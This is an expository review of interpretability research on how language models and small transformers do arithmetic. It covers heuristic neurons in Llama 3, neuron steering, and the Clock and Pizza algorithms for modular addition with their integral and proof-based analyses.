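Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and whole-number division, with operands up to 300. Llama 3 8B gets 97% of the additions right, Pythia 6.9B 30% and GPT-J 23%, and the two weaker models get fewer than 10% of the subtractions right. Because the researchers searched for circuits using only prompts that the model answers correctly, their findings about the weaker models apply to only a minority of sums.

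In Llama 3 8B, faithfulness averages 0.96 across operators, but multiplication reaches only 0.90, even with 20 attention heads where the other operators need six. Probes could read the answer at "=" only from layer 16 onwards, so the researchers searched the last 16 layers for the neurons that produce it.

They patched each neuron there separately. Let $r$ be the correct answer to the original prompt and $r'$ the correct answer to the other prompt, with $P$ and $P^*$ for the probabilities before and after the patch. The neuron's effect is

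$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')}+\frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right)-1$$

averaged over prompts. Both fractions equal 1 if the patch changes nothing, so the effect is then zero. If a patch raises $r'$ from 0.1% to 1% and lowers $r$ from 90% to 60%, the fractions are 10 and 1.5, so the score mostly reflects the gain of an unlikely answer. This could have distorted the ranking, but Nikankin and colleagues report that the most effective components are the same when they use logits.

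Keeping the 200 neurons with the largest effects in each layer was enough for high faithfulness and gave 3,200 neurons for each operator. On average, 54% of the neurons that appear in at least one of two operators' sets appear in both. For sets of 3,200, that is about 2,240 shared neurons, or 70% of each set.

Some neurons encode facts about a single number much earlier. In the first MLP, at the operand's position, one neuron is active for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and a third for numbers ending in 8. Here too, about 1% of the layer's neurons are enough for high faithfulness.

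### Rules about operands and rules about results

For each of the 3,200 neurons, Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activation at "=" on a grid, with the first operand on one axis and the second on the other. Many grids had recognisable patterns. One neuron in layer 24, for example, is strongly active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, which form a diagonal band on its grid.

They then applied the logit lens to each neuron's output vector. If a neuron's activation depended on both operands, its output vector often raised the logits of matching answers. They call this a direct heuristic. If the activation depended on only one operand, the output vector often had no visible relation to the answer and seemed to encode information for later neurons. They call this an indirect heuristic.

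The researchers defined five types of rule from these plots. The table gives an example of each that fits "226-68=", where there is one.

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example for 226 − 68 = 158 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Residue | An operand or the result leaves a given remainder | The first operand is even |
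| Digit pattern | Certain digits of an operand or the result match | The tens digit of the result is 5 |
| Identical operands | Both operands are the same | None |
| Several results (division only) | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers | None |

Actual neurons fit these types with varying neatness:

| Operator | Layer and neuron | Label | Number tokens with the highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
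| + | 31, 9208 | Result 240–270 or 250–300; tens digit 5 | 254, 255, 253, 256, 250 |
| + | 31, 2919 | Result has tens digit 6, or ends in 64 | 164, 163, 464, 363, 63 |
| + | 17, 1463 | Either operand leaves remainder 2 on division by 5 | 2, 542, 792, 979, 372 |
| − | 29, 1647 | Result divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576, 336 |
| × | 30, 9988 | An operand or the result is divisible by 13 | 585, 936, 546, 637, 975 |
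| + | 22, 14024 | None | 844, 839, 568, 216, 636 |

Neuron 9988 is a clean example because its ten highest-scoring tokens are all multiples of 13. The top ten for neuron 1647 are all multiples of 16, but its label is too loose because the list of types has no divisor above 15. Neuron 1463 shows why researchers separate indirect from direct heuristics. If both operands leave remainder 2, the sum leaves remainder 4, yet nine of the neuron's ten highest-scoring tokens end in 2, which suggests that it passes on information about an operand.

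### How a neuron gets its label

Nikankin and colleagues automated the labelling. To test whether a neuron follows the rule "the result ends in 8", for instance, the program takes these steps:

1. It records the neuron's activation on every pair of operands.
2. Because this is a rule about the result, it multiplies each activation by the score that the neuron's output vector gives to the correct answer. The product is the neuron's direct contribution to that answer. For rules about operands, it skips this step.
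3. It counts the prompts that fit the rule. Call this number $k$.
4. It takes the $k$ prompts with the highest values and computes the share of them that fit the rule.

If the share reaches 0.6, the neuron gets the label. A neuron can have several labels. This procedure gave at least one label to 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator.

The researchers had no independent record of what these neurons do, so they set the threshold by checking examples themselves and balancing false matches against missed ones. At the threshold of 0.6, up to 40% of the prompts that activate a neuron most strongly can not fit its rule.

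The threshold is also much stricter for narrow rules than for broad ones. Random activations would score about 0.1 on "the result ends in 8", because about a tenth of results do, but about 0.5 on "the first operand is even". If the activations follow bell curves with equal spread, a neuron passes the test for even operands when its average is just half a standard deviation higher for them. There are also many labels to try, including 83 possible remainders for each operand and for the result. The 91% figure therefore shows that most of these neurons follow some recognisable pattern, but not how completely the labels describe them.

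### A tally for 226 − 68

The answer to "226-68=" is 158, which lies between 150 and 180, has 5 as its tens digit, ends in 8 and is even. The next table adds up the contributions of four neurons, one for each of these rules, to the logits of five candidate answers. The range rule belongs to the real neuron in layer 24. The other three neurons and all the amounts are illustrative.

| Rule about the result | 158 | 159 | 168 | 148 | 258 |
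|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Last digit is 8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Even | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Each of the four neurons raises the logit of 158 along with those of many other answers. The other answers differ from neuron to neuron, so only 158 gets all four contributions. Its logit is 0.3 higher than that of 168, which makes it 1.35 times as likely as 168. With ten neurons for each rule, the difference would be 3, and 158 would be about 20 times as likely.

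The effect of removing a neuron depends on what the other neurons contribute. Without the tens-digit neuron, 158 and 168 tie at 0.9. Without the neuron for even results, 158 still leads by 0.3, because the second-highest answer is also even. The table leaves out indirect heuristics. A neuron that is active because 226 is even adds nothing visible to the score of 158, but it may change how active later neurons are.

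### Switching off the neurons

If this account is right, removing all the neurons with one label should reduce accuracy more on sums that fit the label than on other sums. For each label, Nikankin and colleagues chose 100 prompts that fit it and 100 that don't, then set the activations of the labelled neurons to zero. Accuracy on the prompts that fit dropped from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. For most labels, accuracy dropped less on the other prompts.

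The model still got most of the affected sums right. The researchers give two reasons. First, each sum fits several rules, so other neurons still make the correct answer more likely. Second, many neurons are inactive on some of the prompts their label covers, so removing them there makes no difference.

In another experiment, they removed many rules at once for a single prompt. They listed the labels that fit the operands and the correct result, then zeroed the neurons that scored highest for matching those labels. Accuracy fell far more than when they zeroed the same number of neurons whose labels did not fit. This held for all four models, and the effect was stronger in Llama 3 70B than in Pythia 6.9B or GPT-J.

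The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the labels. A neuron whose label doesn't fit a prompt is usually less active on it, so zeroing that neuron has little effect, whatever its function. The test sums also come from the same grid as the labels. Even so, the researchers chose the neurons for each prompt using only the labels, and those neurons mattered for the answer. This is good evidence that the labels capture when a neuron matters, but weaker evidence that each neuron contributes exactly the rule in its label.

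### Wrong answers and training history

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the sums it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons, so a shortage of matching neurons doesn't seem to explain the errors. They then added up how much the heuristic neurons raised the correct answer's logit, taking account of each neuron's activation and output vector. This total was slightly lower for the sums the model got wrong. They conclude that the model fails mainly because the neurons raise the correct answer's logit too little.

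That explanation is incomplete because the difference was small and the measurement covered only the correct answer. The model gives a wrong answer when another number has a higher logit, so explaining a particular mistake also requires measuring the contributions to that number's logit.

To see when the heuristic neurons form, Nikankin and colleagues examined versions of Pythia 6.9B saved every 10,000 training steps. They started at step 23,000, the earliest version with good arithmetic performance, and ended with the final version at step 143,000. The share of the final heuristic neurons that already had their final label rose gradually. The heuristic neurons that lasted to the end of training accounted on average for 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contributed at the time, so the ones that later disappeared mattered less.

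To check whether the model used a different method before the heuristics took over, the researchers repeated the prompt-by-prompt knockout on each saved version. Zeroing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero every time, while zeroing random heuristic neurons had much less effect. They found no sign of a separate method that works without these neurons between steps 23,000 and 143,000. The test didn't cover earlier steps, and the model gets only 30% of additions right even when fully trained.

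### Did the researchers impose the types?

The study's most obvious weakness is that people chose the types after looking at the plots. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a method without human bias would be better. Someone who expects ranges and last digits will notice them. If a neuron is active for results from 150 to 180, that range might equally be one peak of a slow wave, which affects whether the whole collection has a short description. About 290 neurons per operator got no label, and the researchers could not recognise a pattern in the examples they looked at, so these neurons may follow rules that nobody has thought of.

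In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for groups of neurons without specifying their functions in advance. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, mostly ordinary text from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical sources. For each prompt, they used gradients to estimate which five neurons in each layer most influenced the prediction. They linked neurons that were selected together unusually often, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups.

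A group of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 handles addition, and a group of 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21 handles multiplication and division. After "are 43 active cases (40 at the border and", the model predicts "three", but without the addition group it predicts "four". The multiplication group is involved in completing "2\*8=", completing "799 = 17 x" with 47, and converting 112 km into miles.

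When Shilov and colleagues kept the eight addition neurons and ablated nearly all the others in those two layers, the predictions barely changed on a range of addition prompts. The other layers were intact, so this doesn't show that eight neurons are enough to add. It does show that groups of neurons for arithmetic can emerge from a search of ordinary text, without anyone listing types of rule. The search was not entirely neutral, because the researchers supplemented the text with as many as half a million prompts aimed at behaviours already known to depend on few neurons. The experiment also doesn't establish whether "range" and "residue" correctly describe what the neurons do.

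Shilov and colleagues examined redundancy most closely in a group of six neurons that makes the model follow "an" with a word starting with a vowel. Removing any one neuron had almost no effect, but removing several together disrupted the prediction, similar to the arithmetic knockouts. However, a single neuron was critical in a group that copies words from earlier in the text, so not all of these groups have this redundancy.

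### Steering the answer

In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, a paper from the interpretability workshop BlackboxNLP, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model give particular wrong answers to addition problems. This is a more demanding test than making the model fail by zeroing neurons. They selected the 320 neurons with the largest patching effects in the last 16 layers of Llama 3 8B. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1%.

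They then trained a linear classifier to predict a digit of the result from the 320 activations. It was over 90% accurate for each of the three digit positions. They ranked the neurons for each digit by the size of the classifier's weights. To change 136 into 137, for example, they zeroed the top 50 neurons for "ends in 6" and set the top 50 for "ends in 7" to their average activation on sums that end in 7.

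This produced the intended digit in 81.4% of cases across all pairs of last digits. The rate was 68.1% for the tens digit and 39.0% for the hundreds digit, with 100 neurons. For the last digit, the rate was lower in other models, at 49.4% in Llama 3.2 3B and 42.3% in Llama 3 70B. For subtraction in Llama 3 8B, the rate was 61.4% with 150 neurons.

Success depended on the digits involved. Changing a final 0 to 1 worked 98.6% of the time and changing it to 9 worked 93.4% of the time, but changing it to 4 worked only 29.9% of the time. The digit 9 is next to 0 on a circle with period 10, even though it is the farthest digit from 0 on a line. Du and colleagues found that changes of 4 or 5 were often difficult and suspect a connection with the helix. If every neuron followed a separate rule for one digit, there would be no obvious reason for 4 to be so much harder to reach than 9.

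The same method corrected 213 of 388 wrong last digits, but it only works if someone already knows the right digit.

Du and colleagues also tried the overlap procedure with its threshold of 0.6, and it labeled only 66 of their 320 neurons (21%). This is far below the 91% that Nikankin and colleagues report, but the two studies used different lists of rules. Du and colleagues tested only single digits of the result, so a neuron that responds to results between 240 and 270, or to even first operands, would get no label. The low figure does show that a neuron can carry useful information about a digit without having its strongest activations concentrated on that digit. The classifier can use graded differences in activation, including unusually low activation, whereas the overlap procedure uses only the prompts that activate a neuron most strongly.

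### The same neurons in words and code

All these labels come from prompts such as "36+59=", and they would be less interesting if word problems or Python code used different neurons. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared symbols, word problems and code in Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama models. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multiplication varied with the format, from 65% in word problems to 75% in symbols and 97% in code.

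They ranked the neurons in the late layers separately for each format. The three rankings overlapped most when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and overlapped less as they added less important ones. For addition and subtraction, keeping roughly 100 to 500 common neurons per layer and ablating the rest of the late MLPs restored nearly full faithfulness. Removing only the common neurons reduced faithfulness quickly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

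Then they took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activations of the common neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, using about 50 neurons per layer, and 80% to 85% of the failures in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures in one format arise mostly because the same neurons have the wrong activations, not because the model uses a different circuit. The experiment only partly supports this, because the successful run had already computed the answer and the copied activations may simply contain it. The transfer does show that the later stages of the model use these activations in much the same way in every format.

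The labels were less stable across formats than the neurons were. On average over the four operators, only 30.6% of the common neurons had exactly the same set of label families in all three formats. The share was highest for addition (53.9%) and lowest for multiplication (20.1%). An exact match is a strict test because one neuron can have several labels, and the average overlap between two formats' sets was 0.75. Still, a neuron that contributes to addition in every format doesn't necessarily follow the same named rule in each.

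For addition written in symbols, nearly four in five of the labels on the common neurons concerned the result. This fits the division between direct and indirect heuristics, since a late neuron can promote likely answers regardless of how the prompt presented the operands. Feucht and colleagues found that their 28 addition neurons in layer 18 are also involved in answering questions about months, weekdays and hours, which are not explicitly about sums.

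### Arithmetic neurons and language

Stolfo and colleagues had tested whether components that serve several formats are important for any prediction, or for any prediction of a number. They studied layer 19 of GPT-J, but ranked the 4,096 coordinates of the MLP's output, not its hidden neurons. Of the 400 most important coordinates, half were the same for arithmetic in digits and in number words. Only 22% to 23% were also important when the model had to repeat a number from the prompt, and 9% to 10% were also important for factual questions, which is about the overlap expected by chance.

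*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compares whole circuits in five models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families. Each circuit consists of the 2.5% of connections between attention heads and MLPs that are most important for one task. The paper then tests how well the circuit for one task performs another.

Calculating "2 \* 1 + 3" and calculating the same expression in words used similar circuits. Spelling out "2 \* 1 + 3" as "two times one plus three" used a different circuit, although the input was the same as for the calculation. Circuits for grammatical tasks, such as choosing "are" after a plural noun, worked poorly for arithmetic, and vice versa. Circuits for finding the first operation to carry out in an expression and for finding the head word of a phrase were not interchangeable either, even though both tasks require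 working out a structure.

The separation is less clean for some pairs of tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for spelling out an expression could also calculate reasonably well, which Kisako and colleagues attribute to extra connections included by the fixed 2.5% cut-off. They used only one method of finding circuits, and they warn that a few influential connections could serve several tasks even where the overall overlap is small. Their analysis also treats each MLP as a single unit, so two tasks could use the same connection to an MLP but different neurons inside it.

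## Modular addition in small networks: many neurons, one formula

Labels such as "the result ends in 8" describe Llama 3's neurons one at a time and don't show whether all of them follow a single rule. Researchers have found such a rule for a simpler task, modular addition, where the answer is the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by a fixed number $p$. On a clock face, $p$ is 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1. Small networks that learn only this task use hundreds of neurons, but a short formula describes their combined output.

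Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo $p = 113$. The prompt consists of $a$, $b$ and "=", and the network chooses one of 113 answers. It has four attention heads, 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 numbers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

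### Adding angles

The trained network places every number on several circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$, and the network stores its coordinates $\cos wa$ and $\sin wa$. The angle of the sum is $w(a+b)$. A network that holds only coordinates can find the coordinates of the sum with two school identities:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

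$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

The wrap-around takes care of itself, because subtracting $p$ from the sum changes the angle by a whole number of turns. To score a candidate answer $c$, the network compares the angle of the sum with the angle of $c$:

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc$$

For each $c$, the values $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ are constants that the output weights can store, so this step is only a weighted sum. Adding up the scores from a few frequencies gives

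$$\mathrm{logit}(c) \propto \sum_k \cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. This is the Clock algorithm.

With $p = 13$, the sum 5 + 11 = 16 leaves a remainder of 3. For $k = 1$, each step around the circle is 27.7°, so 5 is at 138.5° and 11 is at 304.6°. The cosine identity gives (−0.749)(0.568) − (0.663)(−0.823) ≈ 0.12, which is the cosine of 83.1°, the angle of 3. The table shows the score of every candidate answer on this circle and on the one with $k = 5$.

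| Candidate answers | $k=1$ | $k=5$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.89 | −0.75 | 0.14 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 0 and 6 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 7 and 12 | −0.35 | −0.97 | −1.33 |
| 8 and 11 | −0.75 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| 9 and 10 | −0.97 | −0.35 | −1.33 |

On the $k = 1$ circle alone, 3 scores only 0.11 higher than its neighbours, 2 and 4. The $k = 5$ circle places 2 and 4 far from 3, and adding the scores from both circles gives 3 a lead of 1.31 over the next-highest answer. With $p = 113$, a single frequency would give a lead of only 0.0015, so a network needs several frequencies.

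### The evidence in the weights

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it follows the Clock formula, the map from its 512 neurons to the 113 logits should need only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Ten directions reproduce this map with an error below 0.55% of its size. The activity of the neurons along these directions should follow $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$, and these functions explain between 93% and 98% of its variance. The formula, with one adjustable coefficient per frequency, explains 95% of the variance in the roughly 1.4 million logits over all inputs and answers.

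Most individual neurons are also simple. For 433 of the 512, a polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in activation. Replacing the activations of all 433 with these polynomials raised the loss (the error measure that training minimises) by only 3% and did not change accuracy.

Ablations confirmed that the network depends on these waves. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, but removing any other frequency did not raise it. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, so most of what the formula leaves out is noise that slightly worsens the network's performance.

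The researchers then applied the same ablations to earlier stages of training. The five-frequency computation grew gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed most of this process.

The Clock algorithm multiplies $\cos wa$ by $\cos wb$, but a neuron in this network only adds up its inputs and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP outputs the right products, but they did not show how its neurons compute them.

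### Averaging two points instead

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that don't seem to multiply at all. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer with $p = 59$. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed the attention so that it always gave $a$ and $b$ equal weight, and the MLP received only the average of the two points on each circle. For the first coordinate, this average is

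$$\tfrac12(\cos wa + \cos wb) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}$$

and the second coordinate is the same with a sine in place of the last cosine. The average therefore lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction is half the angle of the sum. Zhong and colleagues call the method Pizza because each possible answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices.

In the example with $p = 13$ and $k = 1$, both 1 + 2 and 8 + 8 give 3. Their averages lie at 41.5° and 221.5°, which are opposite directions. Doubling the angle turns both into 83.1°, the angle of 3. The MLP's job is this doubling, and the resulting logits are

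$$\mathrm{logit}(c) \propto \sum_k \left|\cos\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

The new factor depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. For 8 + 8 it is 1 on every circle, and the answer 3 leads by 1.31, as under the Clock algorithm. For 5 + 11, the two points are nearly opposite on the $k = 1$ circle. The factor is 0.12 on that circle and 0.57 on the other, and the lead falls to 0.28. If two points were exactly opposite, their average would be the centre of the circle, whatever their sum. A network that uses Pizza therefore also needs several circles because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another.

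Zhong and colleagues used the factor to tell the algorithms apart. They measured what share of the variation in the correct answer's logit remains among pairs with the same difference $a - b$. This share was 0.17 in the network with fixed attention, so the difference accounted for most of the variation, and 0.85 in the network with ordinary attention. They also compared how the logits respond to small changes in each input. Both inputs have the same influence in an average, but in a product the influence of $a$ depends on $b$. The responses to the two inputs were 99% similar with fixed attention and 33% similar with ordinary attention.

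When the researchers kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula explained 75%. The network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. The errors with one circle occurred at particular differences between $a$ and $b$, as the factor predicts.

When the researchers mixed fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions, the networks changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention grew. Many networks fit neither type. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had clean circles in their embeddings by the researchers' strict criterion. Others placed the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

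### Neurons as terms of an integral

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every input and confirmed that it doubles the angle. They also gave a small construction that does this approximately, using the fact that $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. At $t = 22.5°$, the construction gives 0.54, while $\cos 2t$ is 0.71. *Modular addition without black-boxes* explains how a real network uses many neurons to get a more accurate result.

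The study examines a fixed-attention transformer with $p = 59$, 512 neurons and four main frequencies. Almost every neuron responds to one frequency. Such a neuron's activation is proportional to $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(x - \varphi))$, where $x = w(a+b)/2$ is the direction of the average and the phase $\varphi$ is the direction in which the neuron responds most strongly. Its output weights over the candidate answers $c$ form a wave, $\cos(wc - 2\varphi)$, whose phase is almost exactly twice the input phase ($R^2$ above 0.99). The neurons' phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

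A sum over many evenly spread phases approximates an integral over all phases. Leaving out $c$ for the moment, the integral is

$$I(x) = \int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(x-\varphi))\,\cos 2\varphi \; d\varphi$$

Substitute $\theta = \varphi - x$. The limits can stay the same because the function repeats after a full turn. Expanding $\cos(2\theta + 2x)$ gives

$$I(x) = \cos 2x \int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta)\cos 2\theta\, d\theta \;-\; \sin 2x \int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta)\sin 2\theta\, d\theta$$

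The second integral is zero, because its values at $\theta$ and $-\theta$ cancel. In the first, ReLU leaves only the half-turn where the cosine is positive:

$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \cos\theta\,(1 - 2\sin^2\theta)\, d\theta = \Big[\sin\theta - \tfrac23 \sin^3\theta\Big]_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} = \tfrac23$$

So $I(x) = \tfrac23\cos 2x$, which is $\tfrac23\cos w(a+b)$. Replacing $\cos 2\varphi$ with the full output wave $\cos(wc - 2\varphi)$, the same steps give $\tfrac23\cos w(a+b-c)$, the score the network needs for each answer $c$. The length of the average, $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, passes through ReLU as a multiplier. If $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$ is negative, the point is on the opposite side of the circle, but doubling the angle turns this half-turn difference into a full turn, so the result is the same.

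Even five neurons give a close approximation. Suppose their phases are 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, and $x$ is 40°. Only the neurons at 0° and 72° are active, with activations 0.766 and 0.848. Their outputs point towards the doubled phases, 0° and 144°, which are both far from the exact answer of 80°. Adding these outputs as arrows whose lengths are the activations gives an arrow that points to 80.9°.

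For one frequency in the trained network, neighbouring phases are on average 0.054 radians apart, which implies about 116 neurons. Each neuron corresponds to one rectangle under the curve. A rectangle of average width and the greatest possible height has an area of 0.054, compared with 0.667 for the whole integral. Removing such a neuron would therefore change the output for that frequency by at most about 8% and would not affect the other frequencies.

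The researchers trained 150 more networks with different random starting weights. They repeated the analysis on the 100 of the 151 networks in which every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. For 82% of the frequencies in these networks, every measured error in the integral approximation was below 10%. The phases were less regular than in the main example, and only 54 of the 100 networks passed a test for roughly even spacing.

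### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Agreement on test inputs shows that a formula fits, but not how much of the network's computation it accounts for. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter standard, which is to judge an explanation by how short a proof it yields and how strong a guarantee of accuracy that proof gives. Running a small network on every input proves how accurate it is without requiring any understanding of how it works. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with far less computation.

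The researchers tested the idea on one-layer transformers with one attention head and no MLP, trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number just below it, and copies whatever it attends to. There are about 17 million possible inputs. The table compares three of the 102 proof strategies they tried, averaged over 151 networks.

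| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The proof in the second row uses the way attention blends its inputs. If the network is right on certain simple sequences, it must also be right on the sequences that combine them. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third proof uses more of the explanation, including the fact that small numbers get little attention. It is another 16 times shorter but lowers the proven accuracy much more.

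The guarantee drops because a proof must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. An ordinary ablation would replace the omitted parts with zero or an average, but the proof in effect uses whatever values would do the most damage. Gross and colleagues found that small approximation errors in several weight matrices could combine, in the worst case, into an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They suspect there is often no short reason why such errors cancel in practice, which would limit the method even for networks people understand well.

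*Evaluating Explanations* notes that the standard can be used to grade any explanation, however researchers found it, because only the proof it supports matters. *Modular addition without black-boxes* applies the standard to the integral explanation. Checking the MLP by brute force means running all its weights on every input, while the integral explanation requires only one pass over the neurons. The rectangles approximate the area under a curve whose slope is never steeper than 2, so each rectangle's width and position limit its error. The sum of these limits bounds the total error for all $a$, $b$ and $c$ at once.

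For the four frequencies, this gives upper bounds of 0.48 to 0.70 on the relative error. The researchers tried every input and found that the actual error is between 0.03 and 0.05. A bound below 1 shows that the explanation captures something real, because an empty explanation could not provide one. But for all four frequencies, the bound is more than ten times the actual error. The proof adds up the errors of all the rectangles as if none cancelled, and the researchers had no computationally efficient way to show how much they cancel. The bound also concerns how well the MLP matches the formula and does not by itself guarantee that the network gives the right answers.

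### One algorithm or several?

The integral explains how a network can use Pizza, but it left a puzzle. Over all the logits of the fixed-attention network, the Clock formula has an $R^2$ of 0.98 and the Pizza formula only 0.86, although this network cannot multiply its inputs in the attention block. *Modular addition without black-boxes* traces the discrepancy to a weak second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. Its contribution is proportional to

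$$-\cos w(a-b)\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

If $a$ and $b$ are opposite on the circle, $w(a-b)$ is half a turn, so this term adds the most to the right answer's score when the main term is zero. If $a = b$, it subtracts a little from a score that is already high. Together, these effects even out the network's confidence, so the logits resemble those of a Clock. The calculation is only approximate because it treats the two waves separately, although they pass through the same ReLU.

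Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that networks do not learn the Clock representation in practice. They looked at each neuron's input before ReLU, which in all the designs they studied is close to

$$\cos(wa + \varphi_a) + \cos(wb + \varphi_b)$$

If the two phases are equal, this is the Pizza average seen from one direction. A later analysis compared the neurons for one frequency in each of the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had classified as a Clock and a Pizza. In both networks, two directions explained over 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as averages do, whereas the Clock algorithm would put them on a circle. The neurons of the supposed Clock were also most active when $a$ and $b$ were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had taken as a sign of Pizza.

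This only partly contradicts the 2023 work. Nanda and colleagues fitted their formulas to activations after ReLU and to logits, and the integral shows how products of sines and cosines can arise there from inputs that are only sums. The Clock formula still describes the output well. The dispute is about whether the network forms the angle of the sum before its neurons act.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a common template named after the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies that the remainders on division by 7 and 13 determine any whole number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder leaves a set of possible numbers, and only one number is in both sets. A prime $p$ has no factors like 7 and 13, but each frequency still favours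 a set of answers that are close together on its circle, and only the right answer is favoured by every frequency.

Their theorem estimates how many frequencies this takes. Suppose that a network uses $m$ random frequencies, so that the right answer scores $m$. With probability at least $\rho$, it leads every other answer by more than $\delta m$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

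For a 90% chance of a lead of one tenth ($\delta = 0.1$), this gives 6 frequencies for $p = 113$ and only 13 for a $p$ of around a million. In experiments, the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of $p$. However, networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learned all of the roughly $p/2$ possible frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

The template is broad enough to fit any neuron whose input is a single wave, because such a neuron is active on a run of neighbouring points on its circle. The evidence that all these networks share an algorithm therefore mainly shows that their neurons are single waves. The networks could still differ in how they combine those neurons.

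He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, derived the combined output in full for a two-layer network. They trained 512 neurons with $p = 23$, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies. The derivation replaces ReLU with squaring and assumes equal magnitudes and balanced phases. The Pizza factor is then squared, and for each frequency

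$$\cos^2\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\cos w(a+b-c) = \tfrac12\cos w(a+b-c) + \tfrac14\cos w(2a-c) + \tfrac14\cos w(2b-c)$$

Summed over all frequencies, each cosine on the right cancels everywhere except at one value of $c$. The logits are therefore flat except for a peak at $a+b$ and two false peaks, half as high, at $2a$ and $2b$ (all modulo $p$). For 5 + 11 with $p = 13$, the true peak is at 3 and the false ones are at 10 and 9.

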